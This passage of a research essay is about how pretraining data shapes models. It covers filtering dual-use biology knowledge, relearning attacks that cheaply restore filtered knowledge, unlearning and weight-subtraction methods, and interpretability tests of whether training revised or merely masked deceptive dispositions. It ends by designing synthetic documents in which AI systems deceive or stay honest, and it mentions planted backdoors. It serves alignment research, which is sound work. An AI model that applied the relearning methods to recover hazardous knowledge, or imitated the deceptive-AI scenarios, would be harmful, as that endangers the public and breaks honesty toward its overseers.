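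Deciding when a curve has levelled off takes many runs. The 27-billion-parameter controls in the shipping task had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation and three seeds per dose, the difference between two doses has a standard error of about 6 points. The 12-billion-parameter model gained about 8 points per doubling between 5 and 50 million tokens, so comparing neighbouring doses could easily miss a real increase. Fitting a line through all the doses, or comparing doses at least four times apart, is safer.

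A curve can also be flat because the test has become too easy. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter about 90% of the time at both 190 million and 1 billion tokens, but with conflicting examples it followed the charter slightly more often at the larger dose. Before choosing a dose, a researcher should therefore compare the two highest doses on a harder test, such as one that covers rules missing from fine-tuning or includes a few examples that favour the opposite behaviour.

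Training at the dose where the effect levels off shows how far such documents can move a model. To estimate what a fixed amount of text in the original corpus did, the continued run should instead match the from-scratch run's documents and number of passes, even if a larger dose would give a clearer result. If the from-scratch run contains 20 million target tokens and the continued run 200 million, the transfer ratio R can exceed 1 just because of the larger dose.

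## Imitating data filtering by training on filtered text

A researcher can choose how much exposure to give a model when an intervention adds documents, but when it removes them, the base model has already trained on them. Suppose a subject made up 8% of a model's 550 billion training tokens, and a researcher wants to know how the model would behave if it had never been trained on that subject. The model has already trained on 44 billion tokens about it. If the researcher continues pretraining for 1 billion tokens on text without the subject, the only difference from the sham run is that the sham run includes another 80 million tokens about it. The continued effect C is then the effect of those 80 million tokens, about 1/550 of the exposure that a from-scratch run would remove.

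### Why filtered text leaves old knowledge in place

The substitution could still work if training on filtered text made the model forget. A linear model trained by gradient descent shows why this is slow. Take one copy that has learned the subject and another that hasn't, and let Δ be the difference between their weights. If both now train on the same n filtered examples, the rows of a matrix X, each step changes the difference to

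Δ ← (1 − ηλ)Δ − (2η/n)·XᵀXΔ,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The XᵀX term removes only the parts of Δ that affect predictions on the filtered text. Nothing in that text corrects the other parts, so they shrink through weight decay alone, by a total factor of about

exp(−λ · Σ η).

With a weight decay of 0.1, a 240-step run like Tice and colleagues' continued stage would leave 99.7% of those parts in place. The whole 50-billion-token midtraining stage in *Deep Ignorance*, where the learning rate falls from 0.0003 to zero, would leave about 84%.

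Real networks forget faster than this, because they use the same weights for many subjects. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted questions from four benchmarks into OLMo's training data, four times each, and continued training on ordinary text. The model's advantage on those questions shrank considerably. In separate tests of weight decay, forgetting was faster than weight decay alone would produce, but the time scale ranged from about 120 steps with the strongest setting to 62,500 with a setting of 0.1. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, includes six models that had sensitive text inserted at different phases of pretraining. It shows that a model can forget such text if the text doesn't appear again in training.

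These studies inserted a limited set of passages. A subject that runs through a web corpus is harder to forget, since thousands of documents repeat the same facts in different words. Models can retain much of even a small set. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 200 fictional authors, then on about 20 million tokens of web text. On questions about the 20 authors it was meant to forget, its answers were closest to the truth 52% of the time, compared with 17% for a model that had never trained on those authors.

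Forgotten content can also return. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that a model could reproduce at one checkpoint but not at a later one. Some became extractable again after further training on text that shared short word sequences with them. A filter that removes whole documents on a subject will usually miss such fragments.

### *Deep Ignorance* as the from-scratch standard

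A filtered continuation should be compared with a from-scratch result, and *Deep Ignorance* is the most useful one available because O'Brien and colleagues released their models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. They repeated a small part of the remaining data to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens.

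The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The milder version ran the flagged documents through a small language model trained as a classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only about 5% of midtraining documents. The strict filter caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

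The table gives accuracy in percent. The two knowledge tests use four-option questions about the filtered subject, so guessing gives 25%. The general score is an average over four benchmarks.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Knowledge, lettered options | Knowledge, cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
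| Mild | Mild | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the cloze test, filtering reduced the models' accuracy to about chance, with little or no loss of general ability. The lettered test measures knowledge less reliably, because a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, but some of the remaining questions can probably still be answered without knowing the subject.

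They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models that had trained on everything and then received "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the subject unchanged. The resistance is large only compared with other methods, since one such retraining run takes about 10 hours of H200 time and costs roughly $50.

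### The missing run

Every filtered model in the table had a filter in both pretraining and midtraining, so the table can't show what a late filter achieves alone. When added to an early filter, a stricter late filter made no consistent difference.

The released checkpoints make that test possible. One of them is the unfiltered model after 500 billion tokens, just before midtraining. A researcher could give it the filtered midtraining data and compare the result with the first two rows of the table. Midtraining is one-eleventh of the full run, so this would take about 1,400 H100-hours, or $5,700 at $4 an hour. If K is the knowledge score, with the pretraining data first and the midtraining data second, the transfer ratio is

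R = [K(unfiltered, filtered) − K(unfiltered, unfiltered)] / [K(filtered, filtered) − K(unfiltered, unfiltered)].

Suppose the new model scored 33% on the cloze test. With the strict filter as the reference, R would be (33.0 − 36.3) / (24.4 − 36.3) = 0.28, so late filtering would achieve about a quarter of the full effect. With 1,076 questions, the sampling error of each difference is about 2 points, which makes R uncertain by nearly 0.2, not counting variation between seeds.

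Before paying for the run, the researcher should test the released checkpoint. O'Brien and colleagues chose a midtraining mix rich in science, partly to give the unfiltered model a high score on the knowledge test. If the checkpoint scores close to 25% on the cloze test before midtraining, the model gains most of the measurable knowledge during midtraining, and filtering at that stage has a good chance of preventing this. If the checkpoint already scores close to 36%, training on filtered text would have to remove knowledge the model already has. The filtered mix should also replace the deleted documents with other scientific text, as the mild filter did, because otherwise the model may score lower simply from training on less science.

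### Teaching false content

If training on text that omits a subject doesn't erase a model's knowledge of it, a researcher might try to overwrite that knowledge with false information. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite papers on the filtered subject into two incorrect versions. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the technical content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the midtraining data for models that already had the strict filter.

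The false documents slowed relearning slightly on the lettered test but otherwise gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the models' knowledge scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also produced each document separately, so the errors didn't form a coherent false account that a model could learn.

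This experiment doesn't directly test overwriting, because the models had little knowledge to overwrite. But it shows that researchers can't assume that training on documents with false content only cancels the effect of training on the true content, because the false documents have effects of their own.

### Putting back what a filter removed

Restoring filtered content is much easier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how easy it is at different model sizes. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models from scratch with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, with one seed per condition. Some trained on all the data, and others trained on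 data without viral proteins or without narrower groups of them. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries.

Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse, especially in larger models, and barely affected predictions about other proteins. Continued training on the removed sequences then brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' level. For the largest model, this took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or $47 to $79 of H100 time. That is at most about 0.4% of the roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ operations used to pretrain it.

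Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The two models' accuracy on new viral proteins, measured as a correlation, differed by only 0.001, while a filtered model that had not been recovered scored 0.063 lower. For this kind of knowledge, adding the data late worked almost as well as including it throughout. The main side effect was a small loss on non-viral proteins.

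Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more compute in larger models. These models learned faster from each step, but filtering had also left them further behind. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found instead that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Part of the disagreement may be because Rathi and Radford increased the amount of pretraining data with model size, whereas Maiwald and colleagues kept it fixed.

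### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

A researcher who can't remove content from a trained model can instead return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that content and continue training on filtered data. If the content had not appeared by then, the checkpoint is the same as it would be in a from-scratch run on filtered data, so the final model also matches that run, apart from random variation.

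Rezaei and colleagues tested a shortcut that avoids repeating the later training. They fine-tune the early checkpoint, with weights θ₀, on the unwanted documents to get weights θ₁, and subtract the change from the final model:

θ_new = θ_final − α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets the strength. In one test, they gave OLMo 2 7B false information about well-known people and other entities, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 49.8% to 37.6%. Subtraction with a checkpoint from just before the false documents raised it to 47.8%, recovering 84% of the loss. With a checkpoint about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, accuracy was still 45.7%.

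The shortcut was less successful at recreating the model that had never seen the content. In the test with fictional authors and later web text, subtraction lowered the rate of true answers to 17%, the same as in the unexposed model. But the edited model's answers matched the unexposed model's only 45% of the time, compared with 98% when the same judge compared the unexposed model's answers with themselves. Researchers studying what the model would have done instead of the removed behaviour should therefore retrain.

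Rewinding requires a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any unwanted documents. In these tests, those documents all arrived in one late stage, but a subject in web text usually appears from the first batches. The narrowest filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. If those were of average length, a model 5% of the way through pretraining would already have trained on about 235 million tokens of them, not much less than the 305 million in the deliberate retraining attack. The model may retain less from such early text, but it may still retain some.

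The order of training data also affects the final model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then tried to remove one dataset using only gradients from that dataset. In 13 of 15 comparisons, removal was slowest when the model had learned that dataset last. They also prove, for a linear model, that such methods make two models with different training histories diverge, so they can't both match the same retrained model. They don't study training on the remaining data, so their results suggest only by analogy that a base model that has just finished a midtraining stage full of the unwanted subject is probably a poor place to start.

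### Telling absence from suppression

How quickly a model relearns a subject is better evidence of whether filtered continuation removed the knowledge than a low test score, because the model might still have the knowledge but no longer produce it in response to the test. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on text with medical content filtered out. For comparison, they applied RMU to an unfiltered model. RMU is an unlearning method that trains a model until its internal response to the unwanted text is random. They then fine-tuned all the models on medical papers until each model predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did.

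Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so a test then would have suggested it had the least medical knowledge. But its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up, and a model trained with each medical word or phrase replaced by a blank needed 13 times as many. The small first ratio is a warning that even a model trained from scratch on filtered data may contain more medical knowledge than the filter suggests, since removing whole documents leaves many medical phrases in the rest of the corpus.

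The test also needs a reference model that never trained on the removed data, because a model can relearn quickly without having retained the knowledge. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an example from small image classifiers. Fine-tuning on the remaining classes cut accuracy on the forgotten digits to zero, and refitting only the network's last layer then restored it to 98%. That recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the same refit gave 95% in a network that had never trained on those digits. Features learned from the other digits were nearly good enough to classify them.

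For a filtered continuation, the test could run as follows:

1. Divide the facts in the removed subject into two groups, and write a relearning text that covers only one group.
2. Train the filtered model, the sham model and a reference model that never read about the subject on this text, choosing the best learning rate for each.
3. Measure all three on both groups of facts every few dozen steps. Maiwald and colleagues tested only every 500 steps, and their smallest models had already recovered by the first measurement.
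4. Repeat the training with unrelated text.
5. Give each model the same questions with a passage that contains the answer.

The strongest sign of suppression is improvement on facts that the relearning text leaves out, since the model can't have learned them from that text. Comparison with the reference model shows how much of the improvement comes from better guessing. Recovery after training on unrelated text also suggests suppression. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after harmless fine-tuning, which ideally wouldn't happen in a model retrained without that content.

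The last step distinguishes missing knowledge from an impaired ability to read about the subject. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well when a passage supplied the answer, while models with circuit breaking often failed even then. A model that fails when given the answer has lost the ability to use text on the subject, so its low score on the original test is little evidence of what it remembers.

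Without a reference model, the best substitute is to compare how quickly the filtered model relearns the real subject with how quickly it learns an invented subject of similar difficulty. If it relearns the real subject much faster, it probably still has some knowledge of it, though related general knowledge could also speed up the learning.

### Facts and dispositions

Filtered continuation is more promising for changing dispositions than for removing facts, because a model's tendencies can change while its knowledge stays in place. For example, a model can choose the deceptive option less often without forgetting stories about deceptive machines. In the Pythia pronoun experiment, late text overrode earlier training, but the researchers had rewritten that text to counter the old tendency. Filtering only leaves text out, which counters a tendency much less, and the backdoors that Souly and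 colleagues planted faded only slowly under clean training.

The effect of filtering when training from scratch is also less certain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group. The model trained without toxic and harmful text was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the unfiltered model, and it was easier to get to comply using examples in the prompt. Of the four base models that Sam and colleagues trained, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. When Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI, the misalignment rate of the post-trained model fell by only 4 points.

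When the true effect is this small or its sign is uncertain, continued pretraining on filtered text is informative only if its result differs clearly from the sham run's. Even then, it is evidence only about whether recent text helps sustain the tendency.

### Continuing, rewinding or starting again

The choice depends mainly on when the content enters training and whether the claim is about knowledge or behaviour.

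| Situation | Suitable design | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the content comes after a released checkpoint, for example in midtraining | Continue from that checkpoint on filtered data | An estimate of the full effect of removal |
| The content arrived in one known late stage | Rewind to just before it and retrain; use weight subtraction for screening | An estimate of the full effect of removal |
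| A disposition, with relevant text spread through the corpus | Filtered continuation with a sham run | Whether recent text sustains the disposition; a null result supports nothing |
| Facts or skills spread through the corpus | A from-scratch run | What the model would have known |
| A claim that the model can't easily relearn the subject | A from-scratch run with the relearning test | How durable the ignorance is |

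If a researcher has only enough compute to train a small model from scratch, the result is likely to understate the effect of filtering on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model with medical words blanked out, and found that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the compute. The gap was smaller for smaller models. In the protein study, filtering significantly worsened predictions about mutations only at 650 million parameters and above, so a null result from a much smaller model would not rule out an effect in a larger one. For dual-use biology, the released models from *Deep Ignorance* provide the from-scratch comparison, so a researcher needs to do only the late run.

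## Testing whether the model's internal representations changed

Suppose a model picks the deceptive option much less often after continued pretraining on aligned documents. Training may have revised the features and circuits that produced the deceptive choice, or it may have left them intact and added a small correction that changes their output. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation.

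The revision hypothesis and the correction hypothesis can predict the same misalignment rate, and so the same transfer ratio, at the end of a run, but they differ on what can happen afterwards. Under the correction hypothesis, the older behaviour can return if later training weakens the correction or an unusual prompt bypasses it. A model trained on the documents from the start has no older behaviour to return to. Evidence of a correction is therefore a reason to distrust a single measurement in which the two designs match.

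To make this testable, let h₀(x) be the base model's activations at some layer for the input x, and h_c(x) the continued model's. The correction hypothesis is that

h_c(x) ≈ h₀(x) + g(x),

where g involves only a few directions or components, and removing g restores the old behaviour. The revision hypothesis is that no such small g exists. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, so a good test measures how much of the effect disappears when a given part of the change is removed.

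### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used models whose abilities before fine-tuning they could know exactly. Some were built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights, and others were small transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, occur in a string. Fine-tuning then trained it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one, a kind of correction the paper calls a "wrapper".

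When b had made up only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining, the fine-tuned models relied on this shortcut. They appeared to have lost the ability to count a, but three tests showed that it was still there:

- **Probing.** A linear probe could usually still read the number of a's from the model's activations.
- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old ability and damaged the new one.
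- **Reverse fine-tuning.** Further training on the original task restored full accuracy in about 3,000 steps. A model that had only ever learned to count b needed 4,500.

The difference in the last test is modest. Recovery was much faster, taking 100 to 1,000 steps, when b had been common in pretraining and the model hadn't needed the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After fine-tuning with one method, 12% of stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

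These experiments only partly resemble continued pretraining. Their learning rates were a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and at the higher rate the original computation sometimes changed. Tice and colleagues raised the rate back to its midtraining peak for their continued run, which should make the model's existing computation more likely to change. Reusing an old ability also helped the model on the counting task, but it may not help with a large set of varied documents.

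### The size and rank of the weight change

The simplest internal measurement compares the weights before and after training. For a weight matrix W₀ that becomes W_c, let ΔW = W_c − W₀. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth-observation models, measures the relative size of the change as

ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, applied the same measure to released models. Across eight pairs of base and chat models, the average change ranged from 0.6% to 16%. In versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had continued pretraining on code or mathematics, it was at least 30%.

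The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in which the matrix changed. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning updates are small and stay mostly within the leading directions of the pretrained weights. Continued pretraining changes the weights more. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), training all the weights on up to 20 billion tokens of code or 14.7 billion of mathematics produced high-rank changes. On the same data, LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead, produced smaller gains in the new domain but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

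LoRA can't produce a high-rank change, so a study that uses it is more likely from the outset to find a removable correction. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA also creates strong new directions in the weights, called intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning does not. Changing their strength after training showed that they cause much of LoRA's forgetting. Researchers who lack the memory for ordinary full training could try GaLore or Fira, which save memory in the optimizer instead. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models of up to 350 million parameters from scratch and found that these two methods came closest to the weight changes of full-rank training.

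A high rank doesn't mean that the behaviour depends on the whole change. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, mostly for 10 or 20 billion tokens. They wrote each weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are directions and Σ holds their strengths. Training turned the directions but hardly changed the strengths, and putting the original strengths back made no difference to the models' scores. They could also return up to 60% of the attention heads to their original weights, or drop the weakest half of the directions in ΔW, without a significant loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, restoring about 15% of the heads even raised the mathematics score by up to 4%.

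However, restoring a single head changed the score by less than two points on average, so the new ability was neither confined to one place nor spread evenly over everything that had changed. These tests measured skills such as mathematics, and a disposition could be more concentrated.

### Linear probes and the order of training

In a probing test, a researcher collects short texts in which an AI system behaves well or badly, matched for topic and length, and trains a linear probe on the base model's activations to distinguish the two kinds. The researcher then applies the same probe, without retraining it, to the continued model and the sham model. If training added a correction, the probe should work about equally well on both models, even though they behave differently. If training revised the features, the probe should do worse on the continued model. A new probe trained on the continued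 model then shows whether the distinction has moved to other directions or disappeared.

The old probe won't work on a from-scratch model, because two separately trained networks generally store the same concept in different directions. Comparing the two designs therefore requires new probes, like those Sam and colleagues used for safety data introduced at different times. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects.

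Probes can reveal a difference between the designs in when the model was trained on material, regardless of its content. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence. The facts were about real people, but random strings replaced their names so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from pretraining. The average activations for the six sets lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe.

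The direction mostly reflects how recently the model saw the material, since training on an earlier set again moved that set to the recent end. After thirty more passes over all six sets mixed together, the probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50%, the same as guessing, when the sets were mixed from the start. A continued model should therefore contain a detectable sign that it saw the documents late, which a model trained on them throughout would lack, and later training on ordinary text may not fully remove it.

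This mark is compatible with both hypotheses, because a thoroughly revised model could have it too. The mark would matter more if models used it to treat documents seen late in training differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report which stage a name came from, with about 80% accuracy, but this doesn't show that models use the information without such training.

Tests for the mark in a continued model should use invented names in identical sentence templates, because a probe that separates the late documents from web text might detect only their style. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts implanted through synthetic documents, found that an unmodified Llama model rated most such documents as highly synthetic.

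### Comparing features

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models to find out what training changed. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, a small network that learns a single dictionary of features for both models:

h₀(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ⁰ + b⁰

h_c(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼᶜ + bᶜ.

Here fⱼ(x) is how strongly feature j is active on the input x, and only a few features are active at once. The vectors dⱼ⁰ and dⱼᶜ are the feature's directions in the two models, and b⁰ and bᶜ are constants. If dⱼ⁰ is close to zero and dⱼᶜ is not, the feature appears to be new.

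Many of these apparent discoveries are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard method penalises long feature vectors, and this penalty can shrink the base model's vector to zero even when the base model has the concept. The method can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. Most of the features that looked unique to the chat model were errors of these two kinds. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features instead of penalising all of them, largely avoided these errors.

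They then tested whether the new features affected the output by adding them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model reduced this difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%.

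For a continued run, the crosscoder should train on activations from ordinary text, documents about AI and the test scenarios. If the correction hypothesis is right, nearly all features will keep their directions, and adding a few new features to the base model's activations will reproduce most of the change in behaviour. If the revision hypothesis is right, many existing features will change, and no small set of features will reproduce most of the change in behaviour. Repeating the comparison with a sham run shows how many features change through extra training alone.

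However, Minder and colleagues couldn't use this method to distinguish a new feature from an old one that had become active on different inputs, and a model might revise its behaviour by reusing old features in this way. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive pretraining checkpoints, which can help show when a feature first appeared. Standard crosscoders tend to find shared features, so comparisons with a from-scratch model may need a modified crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model.

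Comparing circuits directly has given less reliable results. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant on updated Wikipedia articles and traced the 50,000 connections that contributed most to naming heads of state. The first pass over the data replaced most of the original connections. This may not reflect real revision, because the original circuit performed best near the end of training, which would be surprising if the model had stopped using it. The study is also limited by its use of LoRA, on only two types of weight matrix.

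Circuits can vary considerably even within one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently a task's examples rely on the same components, and found that this consistency stayed at or below 26% for most of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. Low overlap between the base and continued models is therefore weak evidence of change unless two sham runs overlap much more with each other.

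### Interpolating between the weights

A researcher can also mix the two sets of weights,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_c,

and test the mixtures at, say, λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) defines the loss barrier as

max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ₀) + L(θ_c)],

where the maximum is over all the mixtures. A correction should produce almost no barrier, and the misalignment rate should change smoothly along the path. A high barrier suggests that training reorganised the network. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence, because *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models with a shared early training history can often be mixed without one.

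Published results on mixing models seem to conflict. Borodin and colleagues mixed models whose pretraining they had continued on different subjects and found no notable loss of quality. Wang found that mixing the Qwen2.5 models for code and mathematics with their base model raised the loss by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, which is enough to ruin a model.

But Wang mixed only the transformer blocks, and the loss was this high when all the blocks came from the base model. The real base model predicts ordinary text well, so the high loss probably comes from a mismatch between its blocks and the continued model's embeddings and output layer. A proper test has to mix every parameter. Alibaba also trained its models for much longer than is typical in a study, so a continued run of 1 billion tokens will probably behave more like the runs by Borodin and colleagues.

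### Removing the added component

The most direct test is to find the supposed correction and remove it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to look for it. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few token positions. Adding this average difference, δ, to a model's activations during generation made it produce text like its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts.

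Researchers studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including 20 trained on synthetic documents about false facts. An AI agent with access to the traces that fine-tuning left in the models' internal representations identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

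To remove the trace, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P·h₀ + (I − P)·h_c, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the models had learned to favour the fine-tuning subject regardless of context.

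To test a disposition, researchers should remove δ and then run the misalignment test. If the removal restores most of the old misalignment rate and leaves other abilities intact, training added a correction. If the rate hardly changes, training made either a revision or a correction that depends on the input, which an average over unrelated text would miss. Removing other directions of similar size provides a control.

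Replay, or mixing ordinary text into the training data, strongly affects this test. When the data contained as much ordinary text as synthetic documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject from the traces. Tice and colleagues used that proportion in their continued runs, so a single direction may explain little of their effect. OpenAI used no replay, so a strong trace is more likely in its models. Replay may also weaken the learning itself, as it did for the false facts in Llama 3.2 1B.

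If no single direction accounts for the effect, a researcher can restore the network's base weights one group of components at a time, as Borodin and colleagues did with attention heads, and plot how much of the effect remains. A steep early drop suggests a narrow correction, while a gradual decline suggests a broader change.

The reverse experiment transplants the component into a model that lacks it. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) used it in *What Survives the Reset* to study how one round of training helps the next. Transplanting a single circuit, which continues repeated patterns, into a model with random weights provided about 80% of the benefit of the earlier training. Replacing the circuit with random weights in the trained model removed almost all of that benefit. If a component passes both tests for a disposition, with the sham model as the recipient, that would be strong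 evidence for a correction.

### Reviving the old behaviour

Brief training on neutral text can show whether an old behaviour is still available. The behaviour's return doesn't by itself show why it returned, so the researcher should repeat the probes at each measurement, for example after 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. If the old behaviour returns while the probe results barely change, the features were probably there all along. If it returns only as the features change, the model is relearning it. If it doesn't return, the correction may have changed the model's underlying representations, or the neutral text may have done nothing to weaken the correction.

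Jain and colleagues trained on the original task rather than neutral text, which makes recovery easier. In a study of misalignment, the equivalent would be training on a small set of misaligned examples, which the from-scratch model should also receive. As in the relearning-speed test for filtered knowledge, the result would suggest that an older tendency had survived only if the continued model changed faster than the from-scratch model.

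### Running the tests on matched models

Tice and colleagues released their 6.9-billion-parameter models partly for this kind of work, and they suggest studying them with model diffing, probes and steering. All five tests are feasible, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

| Test | Most useful models | Further training of the models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Baseline, misaligned throughout, misaligned continued | None | One seed per condition |
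| Feature comparison | Baseline and either continued model | None, apart from the crosscoder | Old features that are active on new inputs |
| Interpolation | Baseline and either continued model | None | Separate from-scratch runs may show a barrier anyway |
| Removal | Baseline and either continued model | None | Replay has probably weakened any single direction |
| Revival | Aligned throughout, aligned continued | A few hundred steps each | Choosing text that doesn't teach the behaviour |

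The suite has no sham run, so a researcher should add one. It would take 1 billion tokens of replay, or about 28 H100-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured for models of this size.

The probes are the best place to start because they could help explain why misaligned documents had opposite effects in the two designs after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer representation of misaligned behaviour. If so, newly trained probes should separate aligned from misaligned behaviour more accurately in the base model trained on misaligned documents throughout than in the one produced by continued pretraining. If the probes are equally accurate on both models, that explanation becomes less likely.

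## A worked design for a study

The design below tests whether documents that describe honest AI systems make a model choose the deceptive option less often. It starts with a calibration that trains small models both from scratch and by continued pretraining to measure the transfer ratio. The main study then uses only continued pretraining, on a much larger released model with 12 billion active parameters, such as Nemotron 3 Super. Tests of the model's internals are worth running only once the study has established that the documents, rather than something else about the extra training, changed the model's behaviour.

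| Stage | Runs | Operations | Share of one 6.9B run on 550 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, 1B models from scratch, 20 billion tokens each | 6 | 7.2×10²⁰ | 3.2% |
| Calibration, continued runs, 400 million tokens each | 6 | 1.4×10¹⁹ | 0.1% |
| Main study, 1 billion tokens each | 12 | 8.6×10²⁰ | 3.8% |
| Total | 24 | 1.6×10²¹ | 7% |

These figures use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens and exclude post-training. A full supervised stage for all twelve large models would take 3.5×10²¹ operations, more than twice the total in the table. It can wait until a short stage of 100 million tokens per model shows an effect worth following. The short stages would together take 0.4% of the compute of a full run.

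### Documents and tests

The study needs three sets of synthetic documents. In the target set, an AI system has something to gain by deceiving people but tells the truth. In the opposite set, the situations are the same but the AI deceives people. Each target document and its opposite should come from one outline, so that only the AI's choice and the reasons for it differ. The third set is about an unrelated subject, such as city planning, but matches the other two in generating models, document types and lengths.

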